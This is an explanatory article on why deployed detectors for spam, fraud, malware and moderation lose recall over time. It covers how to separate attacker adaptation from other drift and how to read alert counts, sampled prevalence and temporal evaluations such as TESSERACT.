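# Why deployed detectors lose recall over time, and how to tell attacker adaptation from other change

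## What is adaptation to a detector, and how does it differ from other change?

In computer security and online moderation, a detector is a deployed classifier that scores each input and flags those above a threshold as malicious. It may flag spam emails, fraudulent card payments, Android malware or jailbreak attempts, which are chatbot prompts meant to make a language model break its own rules. Engineers usually train a detector on past inputs that people have labelled as malicious or benign, then use it on new ones. As it ages, it tends to catch a smaller share of attacks.

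Detectors of AI-written text can lose recall for two different reasons. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes users who can keep editing a generated text until the detector rates it favourably, and a steady supply of new language models, for which labelled data are slow and costly to produce. The editing is a reaction to the detector, whereas the new models would have come out anyway. The miss rate alone doesn't show which contributed more to the loss.

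### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a mail filter scores 100,000 messages in a week and, as rarely happens, somebody knows the correct label for each one.

| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all inputs that are malicious, here 1%. Recall is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false negative rate is the share of malicious inputs that it misses, the other 10%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, 990 out of 99,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, 900 out of 1,890, or just under 48%. Precision is this low because benign mail outnumbers spam by 99 to 1, so even a 1% false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct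 flags.

Raising a detector's threshold makes it flag fewer inputs, which generally lowers both recall and the false positive rate. An analyst comparing recall in January with recall in June must therefore either keep the threshold fixed or reset it so that the false positive rate is the same in both months. The two conventions can give different answers.

In symbols, if s(x) is the score of input x and τ the threshold, recall at time t is

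P_t( s(x) > τ | y = malicious ).

Recall decay is the fall in this quantity as the time since training grows. Analysts measure it with a frozen model, which is a detector they do not retrain. With the model and threshold fixed, the value of the expression can change only if the distribution of malicious inputs changes. Prevalence and benign inputs do not affect it.

### How a stream of inputs can change

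Machine learning researchers call any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), concept drift. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, a paper on drift in security data, split that distribution into P(x), which describes the inputs that arrive, and P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. It can equally be split into P(y) and P(x|y). Three of these pieces are useful for thinking about detectors:

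- Prevalence, P(y): a spam campaign ends and malicious mail falls from 1% to 0.5% of traffic, while spam and ordinary mail each look the way they did.
- The look of a class, P(x|y): fraudsters switch from many small card payments to a few large ones.
- The labelling relation, P(y|x): a platform bans a kind of advert that it used to allow, so an identical advert now counts as abuse.

In the spam example, recall stays at 90%, but precision drops from 48% to about 31% because the filter now catches half as many attacks while raising about the same number of false alarms.

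These pieces change together. If fraudsters begin to make payments that resemble a family's holiday spending, the look of fraud has changed, and so has the probability that a holiday-like payment is fraudulent. Kuppa and Le-Khac follow the common usage in which a change in P(y|x) is "real" drift and a change in P(x) is "virtual" drift. Virtual drift can still let attacks through. A model learns its boundary from the regions where it had training data, so attackers who appear in another region may get past it even though the correct labels there never changed.

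These terms describe how the data changed but not why. A fraudster who switches to large payments because the detector blocked small ones produces the same shift in P(x|y) as one who switches because a shop raised its prices.

### What makes drift adversarial

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish adversarial drift by three features. It results only from changes to malicious inputs. It depends on the deployed classifier, because the attacker gathers information about the classifier before trying to evade it. The attacker's goal is to make the classifier fail, so the drift is relevant only if performance drops.

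Of these, only dependence on the deployed classifier separates adaptation from other change. A new ransomware family, written by people who have never encountered the detector, also changes only malicious inputs and may also lower recall. Legitimate senders react to detectors too. A company whose newsletters keep landing in the spam folder will reword them. The detector caused that change, but it affects benign inputs, so it is not attacker adaptation.

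Attacker adaptation is a change in malicious inputs caused by this detector's decisions, meaning that it would not have occurred without them. Independent change is change in the data that would have occurred anyway. Work on predictive models in general makes much the same distinction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates exogenous shifts, such as the ageing of a population, from endogenous shifts, which result from a model's deployment and are known in its field as performative drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) adds that both can be present in the same data stream, which is probably normal for a deployed detector.

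The definition can be put as a small piece of arithmetic. Let R₀ be the detector's recall at launch and Rₜ its recall t months later, with the model frozen and the threshold fixed. Let R*ₜ be the recall that the same frozen model would have had at that later date if nobody had ever acted on its flags or shown them to users, so that attackers had nothing to react to. Then

R₀ − Rₜ = (R₀ − R*ₜ) + (R*ₜ − Rₜ).

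The first bracket is the loss from independent change and the second is the loss from adaptation. If recall fell from 90% to 70%, and would have been 82% in the world without the detector's decisions, independent change accounted for 8 points of the loss and adaptation for 12. Either bracket can be negative. For example, the first would be negative if a surge in some easily caught type of attack raised R*ₜ above R₀. An analyst with good labels can measure R₀ and Rₜ, but R*ₜ has to be estimated because it is the recall in a world that did not happen. Most of the difficulty in attributing decay lies in making that estimate.

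Under this definition, change counts as independent even when attackers are adapting, if they are adapting to some other defence. For example, spammers may rewrite their messages to get past the filter of a large mail provider. A small provider's filter, which the spammers have never tested, then starts missing the new messages too. The small provider would have received the same messages if it had hidden its filter's verdicts, chosen other features or run no filter at all, so its filter's exposure to attackers does not explain the new spam.

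Whether a change counts as adaptation depends on what "this detector" covers. If both providers license one vendor's model, the same change is adaptation for the vendor but independent change for the small provider. Anyone measuring the effect must first decide what the detector covers.

Attackers cannot have adapted to a detector that was never deployed. If a researcher trains a model on apps from 2014 and tests it on apps from 2018, all the recall it loses is independent loss, even if every malware author in the sample spent those four years evading antivirus products. A steep decay curve from such a test is good evidence that malware changes, but it isn't evidence that attackers reacted to the model.

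The term "adversarial drift" can be confusing because it is also used for a kind of poisoning attack. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection Under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* is about attackers who inject false data to simulate drift, so that a system that learns continuously adjusts to a change that never happened. Kuppa and Le-Khac also count this sort of poisoning as adversarial drift. A frozen model can't be misled this way because it doesn't learn from new data, but attackers can still poison the labels that analysts use to test it.

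### Rival explanations for a falling recall curve

Adaptation is one of several possible causes of a drop in measured recall. The most obvious alternative is new attack types. Harang and Ducau, in *Measuring the Speed of the Red Queen's Race*, describe malware drift as a mixture of old campaigns retiring, new ones appearing, and existing ones being modified. Kuppa and Le-Khac similarly distinguish a new class of malware from a variant of a known class with small changes. Neither novelty nor modification proves that attackers were reacting to the detector. *Adapting Malware Detection to Concept Drift*, a blog post that relays research on Android malware, notes that when the operating system changes, malware authors have to support new programming interfaces and drop old ones to keep their software running. An app rewritten for that reason may get past an old detector even if its author wasn't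 trying to evade it.

Composition change is a shift in the shares of different attack types while each type stays the same. For example, a detector might face 800 crude attacks and 200 careful ones a week. If it flags 95% of the crude attacks (760) and 60% of the careful ones (120), its recall is 88%. If half of the crude attacks then disappear, it flags 380 crude attacks and 120 careful ones out of 600, and its recall falls to 83%, although no attacker has changed a message and missed attacks have fallen from 120 to 100.

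Whether that was adaptation depends on why the crude attacks stopped. If the senders gave up because the detector kept blocking them, the change was adaptation. If the police seized their servers, the figures would be identical, but the change would be independent of the detector. Composition change describes the data and can have either cause. The same is true of new attack types, since attackers may invent one because the detector blocked the old one.

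Benign change cannot affect the recall of a frozen model at a fixed threshold, because recall is calculated only from malicious inputs. But it can lead a team to change the threshold, which does affect recall. Suppose legitimate companies adopt a new newsletter format and the filter's false positive rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Users complain, and the team raises the threshold until the rate is back at 1%. The stricter threshold also lets through spam that the filter used to flag, so recall drops even though the spam hasn't changed. An analyst who always compares recall at a 1% false positive rate would record this as decay.

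Measured recall can also change because of errors in the measurement itself. In a survey of machine learning for cybersecurity, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues treat delayed labels and faulty data collection as problems alongside concept drift, and it helps to keep them separate. Label delay is the time between receiving an input and receiving a reliable label for it. If the attacks that people recognise quickly are also the ones that the detector flags, recall for the latest month will look too high at first, then fall as the harder cases are labelled. Measured recall will also fall when a team starts searching for missed attacks and finds some, even if the detector and the attackers haven't changed. Kuppa and Le-Khac warn that corrupted features or labels can give a false impression of drift. They also estimate that labelling even 0.01% of a web stream of a million samples a day, or a hundred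 samples, would take analysts eight hours of continuous work, which helps explain why labels are so scarce.

A policy change falls between these cases. When a platform bans a kind of advert that the detector was previously right to pass, those adverts become misses. The fall in recall is real under the new rule, even though no advertiser has done anything new.

### From Dalvi to Kantchelian

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed in *Adversarial Classification* that almost all data mining assumes that the process generating the data is independent of what the data miner does, and that this assumption is false in spam filtering, fraud detection and intrusion detection. Learners built for concept drift do not solve this problem, because they allow the data to change over time but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself".

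Dalvi and colleagues modelled detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Innocent and malicious inputs come from different distributions, and the adversary can alter only the malicious ones. Each feature it changes reduces its gain from getting an input through. It alters an input when the classifier would otherwise flag it and some gain would remain after the changes. In their example, a spammer will not change an email so much that it no longer helps sell his product.

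Dalvi and colleagues' model reverses the assumption behind concept-drift learners. The adversary changes nothing unless the classifier flags something, so all change in the model is adaptation. The model also assumes that both players fully know each other's costs, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice, and it deals mainly with a single move by each side. It gives designers a convincing reason to expect attackers to respond to a classifier, but it is little help to someone whose two years of logs contain both those responses and unrelated changes.

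*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) used dated data. Baqazi's class slides on the paper, also titled *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, define adversarial drift as changes designed to evade the classifier immediately or to make future evasion easier. The second half of the definition includes poisoning, so it is broader than adaptation as measured with a frozen model. Baqazi describes a detector as a series of models, each produced by retraining, that faces inputs whose distribution changes over time. One experiment split a collection of executable files at mid-April, with 60,000 malware samples in each period, and trained classifiers while keeping the false positive rate below 1%. The conclusion was that tests of security classifiers should respect the order in which samples appeared and avoid random cross-validation, which mixes old and new samples.

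That advice is sound whatever makes the malware change. But the experiment cannot separate the causes, because a new campaign and a version of an old one reworked to evade a detector both fall after the dividing date.

In 2018, Sethi and Kantardzic found only two earlier works that treated adversarial drift as dependent on the deployed classifier: the 2013 paper and one by Barreno and colleagues from 2006. Dalvi and colleagues had made the point before either. Research on drift and research on attacks have remained fairly separate since then. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of more than a decade of Android apps, still describes extensive work on each but too little on how they interact.

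### Why the cause matters

Retraining on recent data is the natural remedy for independent change. If a new version of Android changes how people write apps, a malware detector retrained on recent apps will suit them, and app developers will not change their habits again in response to the retraining.

Sethi and Kantardzic criticize most drift-handling methods for applying this reasoning to attackers, as if the drift were a benign change that an update could fix. When attackers are reacting to the detector, the update gives them something new to react to. Dalvi and colleagues call the contest between spammers and data miners a "never-ending game". Repeated retraining does settle down in some theoretical work, but *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) notes that this work rests on strict assumptions.

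Retraining on fresh labels cannot separate attacks from benign inputs once attackers have learned so much about the training data that their inputs match benign ones on every feature the detector uses. Sethi and Kantardzic take this idea, "data nullification", from Kantchelian and colleagues. Defenders then have to find new features. Sethi and Kantardzic's design, Predict-Detect, tries to avoid this by keeping some informative features in a hidden second model.

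Retraining can still be worthwhile against attackers who adapt. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues describe, every alteration has a cost, and attackers stop when the cost exceeds the gain. A retrained model may force them to make new alterations. How long this helps depends on how fast they respond. If attackers need three months to find a way round each new model and the team retrains every month, each model is replaced before they get round it. *Hitting a Moving Target* describes AI-text detectors as the opposite case, in which the detector stays fixed between training runs and evaders respond in real time. A retrained model may then keep its recall for only a few hours, and the team would probably do better to limit what the detector's verdicts reveal, or to look for features that are hard to fake.

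## Does a fall in alerts mean fewer attacks or more missed ones?

A team has to notice that recall has fallen before it can choose a remedy. But recall depends on the attacks the detector missed, and most teams have no list of those. They do know how many inputs the detector flagged this month and what share of these alerts reviewers found to be malicious. When the number of alerts drops, attackers may have given up, or they may be getting through undetected.

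### What an alert count consists of

Let N be the number of inputs in a period, π the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of the Nπ malicious inputs, the detector flags Nπr. Of the N(1 − π) benign inputs, it flags N(1 − π)f by mistake. Adding the two gives

alerts = N[πr + (1 − π)f],

and dividing the first by the total gives

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

Suppose a detector scores a million inputs a month, with 1% prevalence, 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The table shows one such month and two possible versions of a later month.

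| | Starting month | Attacks halve | Recall halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Attacks flagged | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| False alarms | 990 | 995 | 990 |
| Alerts | 9,990 | 5,495 | 5,490 |
| Precision | 90.1% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Attacks missed | 1,000 | 500 | 5,500 |

The alert counts in the two later months differ by five, although 500 attacks got through in one and 5,500 in the other. Chance alone would move a count of this size by about 74 (its square root) from month to month, and by more if attacks come in bursts, so the team can't tell the two cases apart by their alert counts.

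The odds that an alert is malicious equal [π/(1 − π)] × (r/f), where π is the prevalence of attacks, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Halving recall halves these odds, and halving a small prevalence very nearly does the same, so either change lowers them from about 9 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. Reviewing more alerts doesn't help the team tell the two apart, because it reveals only how many alerts were real attacks, which determines the product πr but not π or r separately. Halving attacks does produce five more false alarms, because more of the events are benign, but to use that difference the team would have to know f to within half a percent of its value.

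When attacks halve, precision falls although the detector is unchanged, as in the earlier spam example. Precision can differ substantially even between reasonable estimates of prevalence for the same kind of input. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), a study of how researchers test malware classifiers, cites estimates of malware's share of Android apps that range from about 6% in industry telemetry to 16.3% in a large research archive. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 85% at the lower figure and 95% at the higher one. On a test set that was half malware, its precision would be 99%. Kan and colleagues therefore insist on a realistic class ratio in testing, and they set malware's share at 10% on average in their own tests.

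### Moving the threshold

The formulas take r and f as given, but the team chooses a combination of the two whenever it sets the threshold. A lower threshold produces more alerts and usually lowers precision, because the newly flagged inputs looked less suspicious.

This can hide a loss of recall. Suppose the scores of benign and malicious inputs follow bell curves of the same width, and the attacks' scores fall until the detector catches half as many attacks as before at its old threshold. The team could respond in several ways.

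| | Recall | False positive rate | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slide | 90% | 0.1% | 9,990 | 90% |
| Threshold left alone | 45% | 0.1% | 5,490 | 82% |
| Threshold lowered to restore the alert count | 62% | 0.39% | 9,990 | 62% |
| Threshold lowered to restore recall | 90% | 4.6% | 54,700 | 16% |

A team with enough reviewers for ten thousand alerts a month has a good reason to lower the threshold whenever the queue runs short. If it does, its alert count stays flat even as the detector's recall falls. Precision drops, but it would also drop if attacks became rarer, because the lower threshold would fill the queue with benign inputs.

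In the last row, recall is back at 90%, but the detector is still much worse than it was because it now raises about 46 times as many false alarms. This is why teams should compare recall over time at a fixed false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, recall fell from 90% to 45%, regardless of how the team later changed the threshold. Fixing the rate also lets teams compare two models whose scores are on different scales.

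The false positive rate is also fairly easy to monitor. Where attacks are rare, nearly all inputs are benign, so false alarms divided by total inputs is close to f, and reviewers already count false alarms. But benign changes can lower recall measured this way, as in the newsletter example, so an analyst who wants to study attackers should also record recall at the old threshold.

### Counts that fell

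Google reported that it kept more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps off Google Play in 2025. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* gives the 2024 figure as 2.36 million and reports Google's explanation that its defences now deter people from trying to publish bad apps.

That may be right. Google also describes expanded checks that warn developers about faults such as broken privacy-policy links before they submit an app, so rejections may have fallen partly because honest developers fixed their apps first. But if bad submissions had held steady and the review process had lost about a quarter of its recall, rejections would have fallen by the same amount. Google's announcement doesn't estimate how many bad apps it published by mistake, which we would need to know to decide between these explanations.

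Both explanations can also be true at once. If the checks deter mostly careless attackers, prevalence and recall fall together, as in the earlier example of crude and careful attacks.

Online platforms report child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). These reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. NCMEC (2025) attributes part of the fall to a new feature that lets platforms bundle reports about a single viral event. The NZ Herald reported that NCMEC counted 29.2 million incidents for 2024 after undoing the bundling. The change in counting therefore explains about 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop and leaves 7 million unexplained.

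NCMEC believes the crimes have not stopped. It says that some platforms are submitting fewer reports and that end-to-end encryption limits what platforms can detect by preventing them from reading users' messages. If that is the cause, the fall resembles the right-hand column of the first table. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on what NCMEC knows about the platforms, because the number of reports alone could not have established it.

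Meta cautions against reading its own removal counts as a measure of success. Meta's *Content actioned* gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Removing them all causes a large spike in the count, mostly because the spam was crude, and the count may then fall sharply even if detection improves. The count also excludes posts and accounts that Meta blocks as they are created, so it would fall if a filter began to stop fake accounts at sign-up rather than a day later.

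A rising count can also mislead. Facebook's actions against terrorism-related content rose from 13.5 million to 16.7 million in the third quarter of 2022. According to Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022), this happened because the banks of known material it matches new uploads against wrongly included videos that broke no rule. The increase came from the false-alarm term in the formula.

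### Sampling what got through

Reviewers can label a random sample of unflagged inputs. In the first table, about 0.10% of unflagged inputs are malicious in the starting month. The share falls to 0.05% if attacks halve and rises to 0.55% if recall halves, so a large enough sample would distinguish the two cases.

Several large platforms publish a figure of this sort and call it prevalence. It covers only the abuse that reached users, whereas the π in the formulas also includes the attacks that the detector flagged. The platforms' figure counts views, so a post seen by a million people weighs more than one seen by ten. "Residual prevalence" is a clearer name for it.

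Meta estimates residual prevalence by reviewing a sample of content views. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, published the first such estimate for hate speech on Facebook, 0.10% to 0.11% of views, and explained why user reports were not enough. People in places with low digital literacy may not know that they can report a post, others report posts from rival sports teams, and some posts reach a large audience before anyone reports them. YouTube had tracked a similar measure internally since 2017. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% of views for the last quarter of 2020 and said that sampling gave a fuller view of content YouTube's systems might be missing.

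After leaked documents led to criticism of Meta's hate speech technology, Rosen (2021), writing for Meta in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, argued that removal counts were the wrong test. He wrote that the company deliberately sets a high threshold for automatic removal and may only limit the spread of posts that fall below it. He also conceded that the proactive rate, the share of removed content that Meta found before a user reported it, does not show how much Meta misses. That rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but a system that removed only ten posts out of a million violations would have a rate of 100% if it found all ten without help from users.

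Hate speech prevalence fell to 0.05% of views, and Rosen attributed a significant part of the fall to better AI systems. But residual prevalence is roughly π(1 − r), which falls when the detector improves (higher r) and also when people post less hate speech (lower π). A fall in prevalence alone is therefore as ambiguous as a fall in alerts.

Together, the two measures show whether there were fewer attacks or more missed ones. Reviewed alerts give the number of attacks caught, the sample gives an estimate of the number missed, and recall is the number caught divided by the total of both. In the example, 4,500 attacks were caught, so recall is still 90% if attacks halved to 5,000, but only 45% if they stayed at 10,000. This calculation works only when both numbers count the same thing. Meta publishes removals as pieces of content and prevalence as a share of views, so an outsider can't combine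 them.

Labellers also make mistakes, which matter a great deal when abuse is rare. Pinterest has a large language model label a daily sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured prevalence follows the same formula as the alert rate, πr + (1 − π)f, where π is the true share of views that are of violating content, and r and f are the labeller's recall and false positive rate. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would report about 0.19%. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat a sudden rise as suspect until people have checked the items that contribute most to it.

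Human labelling can shift too. The measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

### Meta's higher thresholds in 2025

In early 2025 Meta deliberately made its detectors less sensitive, having estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might be mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched some of them off and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Mistakes in the United States fell by half. Removals also fell across a range of policies, and Facebook removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content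 and harassment after policy changes*.

Meta's sampled prevalence stayed about level for most types of violation, although a higher threshold should mean fewer alerts, better precision and lower recall, and so leave more abuse in front of users. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed both increases at least partly to more sharing of such content, and the second also to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

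The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that this combination can't be taken at face value. It puts the fall in Facebook's hate speech removals at 79% and argues that either Meta had been removing huge numbers of posts that nobody would have seen, or its prevalence metric fails to capture the harm. Unless Meta's error rate for hate speech was far above average, fewer mistaken removals can't be the main explanation, because by Meta's own estimate, eliminating all of them would have cut the total by at most 20%.

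The institute's first possibility is more plausible than it sounds, however, because views are spread very unevenly across posts and Meta can limit the reach of a doubtful post without removing it. Loosening the rules would also lower both figures, because newly allowed posts would no longer count as violations in either.

Outside evidence points to some deterioration, though less than the headlines suggest. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate of nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives. In the six months after Meta reduced moderation, threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900. But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million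 to 5.6 million, as Meta began recommending more political content. Per comment, threats and hate rose by about 70%, and bullying did not rise.

A 70% increase is still substantial. It is consistent with a flat figure for Facebook as a whole, since comments to politicians are a small part of what people see there. It also doesn't isolate the effect of lower recall, because wider distribution of political posts may have brought in angrier commenters.

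Published recall figures would help resolve the dispute. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that independent experts asked Facebook in 2019 to publish both recall and precision, and that the company, which already used such metrics internally, gave a non-committal reply. Meta has since begun to publish precision, which its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. A detector could have that precision whether it caught nearly all abuse or only the most blatant tenth.

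## How do rolling temporal splits measure decay?

Malware researchers can calculate a detector's recall on an archive of old apps, which outsiders can't do for Meta's detectors. Each app in the archive has a date, and antivirus companies have had years to decide whether it is malicious. A researcher can train a detector on apps from before some past date, run it on later ones and count the malicious apps it misses. The result depends heavily on how the researcher divides the archive into training and test data.

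TESSERACT is the best-known study of that choice. Kan and colleagues took 259,230 Android apps, dated January 2014 to December 2018, from AndroZoo, a research archive of apps from Google Play and other stores. They labeled an app benign if no antivirus engine on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it and malware if at least four did, and they excluded the rest. They tested Drebin, a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features.

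Most of their results are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and it runs from 0 to 1. A low value of either one pulls it down sharply. A detector with 90% precision and 30% recall has an F1 of 0.45, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.60. Because F1 includes precision, it can fall while recall stays the same, so a falling F1 curve is not by itself evidence of recall decay.

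### From a random split to a dated one

Many malware papers use 10-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles the apps, divides them into ten equal parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The method works well when the order of the data doesn't matter.

Order matters for malware because it comes in families of closely related programs. Shuffling scatters each family across the ten parts, so when the detector is tested on an app from a family that first appeared in 2018, it has probably trained on other members of that family. A detector deployed at the end of 2014 could not have trained on any of them.

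The simplest temporal split divides the archive at a single date. Kan and colleagues trained Drebin and DeepDrebin on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018. Drebin's F1 was 0.47, compared with 0.85 under cross-validation, and DeepDrebin's was 0.36, compared with 0.84.

The difference can't all be attributed to decay, because the cross-validated detectors also had far more training data: nine-tenths of five years of apps, compared with one year for the others. The 0.36 is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the study, Drebin and DeepDrebin miss nearly the same number of malicious apps over the four test years (13,251 and 13,180) and have nearly the same average monthly F1, which is hard to reconcile with overall scores of 0.47 and 0.36. Perhaps the lower score came from a less successful training run. The drop from cross-validation is large for both detectors, but the gap between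 their scores is doubtful.

### Three conditions for a realistic test

Putting the training data first is one of three conditions that Kan and colleagues set:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the benign and malicious apps must come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android.

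They also broke these conditions on purpose to see the effect. The table gives F1 scores with 10% malware in both the training and test data.

| Test design | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps from before and after the training period | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three conditions met | 0.47 | 0.36 |

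Testing on older apps as well as newer ones raised the scores considerably. A detector trained on a family's later members will usually recognise the earlier ones, so past malware is an easy test. Deployed detectors mostly don't face this test, although old malware does come back.

If the benign apps are newer than the malicious ones, the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones rather than malicious apps from benign ones. For example, it may treat the use of a recently added system function as a sign that an app is benign, because the malware in its training set was written before that function existed. The 2019 conference paper that Kan and colleagues later extended used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In it, mismatched dates raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 for Drebin and from 0.32 to 0.65 for MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another.

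On the larger dataset, the same mistake lowered Drebin's score from 0.47 to 0.30 and left DeepDrebin's almost unchanged. This is probably because learning to recognise an app's age helps only when the test data have the same age gap between the classes as the training data. When the gap is different, relying on age gives wrong answers. Mismatched dates therefore make a score unreliable, but they don't always make it too high.

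The effect of an unrealistic malware share is partly arithmetic, because a higher share raises precision and therefore F1. A detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.71 when 10% of the test data is malware and 0.89 when 90% is.

Changing the share of malware in training as well has a much larger effect. When Kan and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, while keeping the dates in order, Drebin's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.80 and DeepDrebin's from 0.36 to 0.84. A detector trained mostly on malware flags apps far more readily, and when the test data contain few benign apps, the extra false alarms barely affect its score. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in newer apps. It uses two samples from Google Play for 2021 to 2023, each with 19,645 malicious apps. Drebin's average score was 0.59 when malware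 made up 42% of the sample and 0.43 when it made up 10%.

Recall at a fixed threshold doesn't depend on the share of malware in the test data, but the two conditions about dates still affect it.

### One frozen model, month by month

A single score for four years doesn't show when performance fell. To find out, researchers freeze the model and score it separately on each month of test data. Some instead plot a cumulative score, which covers all test data up to the current month. The cumulative line is smoother but slower to show a change. If a detector's recall over five months with equal numbers of attacks is 90%, 85%, 80%, 60% and 50%, its cumulative recall at the end is 73%, even though it missed half the attacks in the last month.

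Kan and colleagues summarise a monthly curve with a measure they call Area Under Time, or AUT. If m(k) is the score in test period k and there are N periods,

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [m(k) + m(k+1)] / 2, with k running from 1 to N − 1.

This is the trapezoid rule. It averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results, so the first and last periods have half the weight of the others. For the five recalls above, the averages of neighbouring pairs are 0.875, 0.825, 0.70 and 0.55, and their average gives an AUT of 0.7375.

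A detector whose recall stayed at 73.75% throughout would have the same AUT, as would one whose recall rose from 50% to 90% by the same steps in reverse. AUT measures how well a detector did over a period, which is useful for comparing products, but it can't show whether the detector got worse. Seeing a decline requires the curve itself, or at least the AUT of successive shorter periods.

Over the four test years, Drebin had an AUT for F1 of 0.50 and DeepDrebin had 0.49. The yearly values differ much more.

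| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The four-year averages don't show that DeepDrebin did better in the second year and worse in the third. Shorter windows reveal more changes, with Drebin's three-month AUT down to 0.31 at the start of 2017, back up to 0.55 by the third quarter of 2018, and then down to 0.14 in the last three months. The model was frozen, so the recovery must have come from a change in the apps.

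Recall accounts for most of the loss. Drebin's average monthly recall was 0.49 over the first two years and 0.39 over all four, which implies roughly 0.29 for the last two. Its precision was 0.85 over the first two years and 0.75 over all four.

These figures depend on how readily the detector flags an app. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin on the same year of apps but with malware making up 95% of the training data, its average recall over four years rose from 0.39 to 0.75, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891. Here too, a fair comparison of two detectors needs a fixed false positive rate.

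### Many training dates

In a rolling temporal evaluation, the researcher trains a model on data up to a certain date, freezes it, and tests it on each later period, then moves the date forward and repeats this with a new model. Several starting dates are needed because a single frozen model produces only one decay curve, and its starting date may be unusual.

Chow and colleagues did this with one-year steps, training on 2014 and testing on 2015, then training on 2015 and testing on 2016, and so on. One of their datasets, Transcendent, has the same size, period and source as the data Kan and colleagues used. MalScan, a detector that analyses the pattern of function calls inside an app, had AUTs of 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83 in the four tests. Drebin had 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. A researcher who used only the last pair of years would have concluded that MalScan was slightly better, although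 Drebin was well ahead in the other three tests.

Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. They recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT over several splits. The mean is 0.72 for Drebin and 0.56 for MalScan, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.16. They surveyed 527 papers and found 42 Android malware datasets, only seven of which came with an evaluation on different temporal splits.

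The researcher also has to decide how much history to include in each model's training data. With an expanding window, each model is trained on everything before its date, so a 2018 model is trained on four years of apps and a 2015 model on only one year. With a sliding window, each model is trained on a period of fixed length, such as the previous twelve months.

An expanding window is closer to what many teams do, and it helps with attacks that return. Chow and colleagues heard from industry partners that malware still circulates years after it first appeared, and a model trained only on the last twelve months may miss it. But later models in an expanding evaluation have more data as well as newer data, so it is unclear which improved them. A sliding window is better for studying decay because it keeps the time span constant, though the amount of data can still vary unless the researcher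 also draws equal numbers of apps from each period. A team should run both if it can, because a large advantage for the expanding window would suggest that old attacks are still in use.

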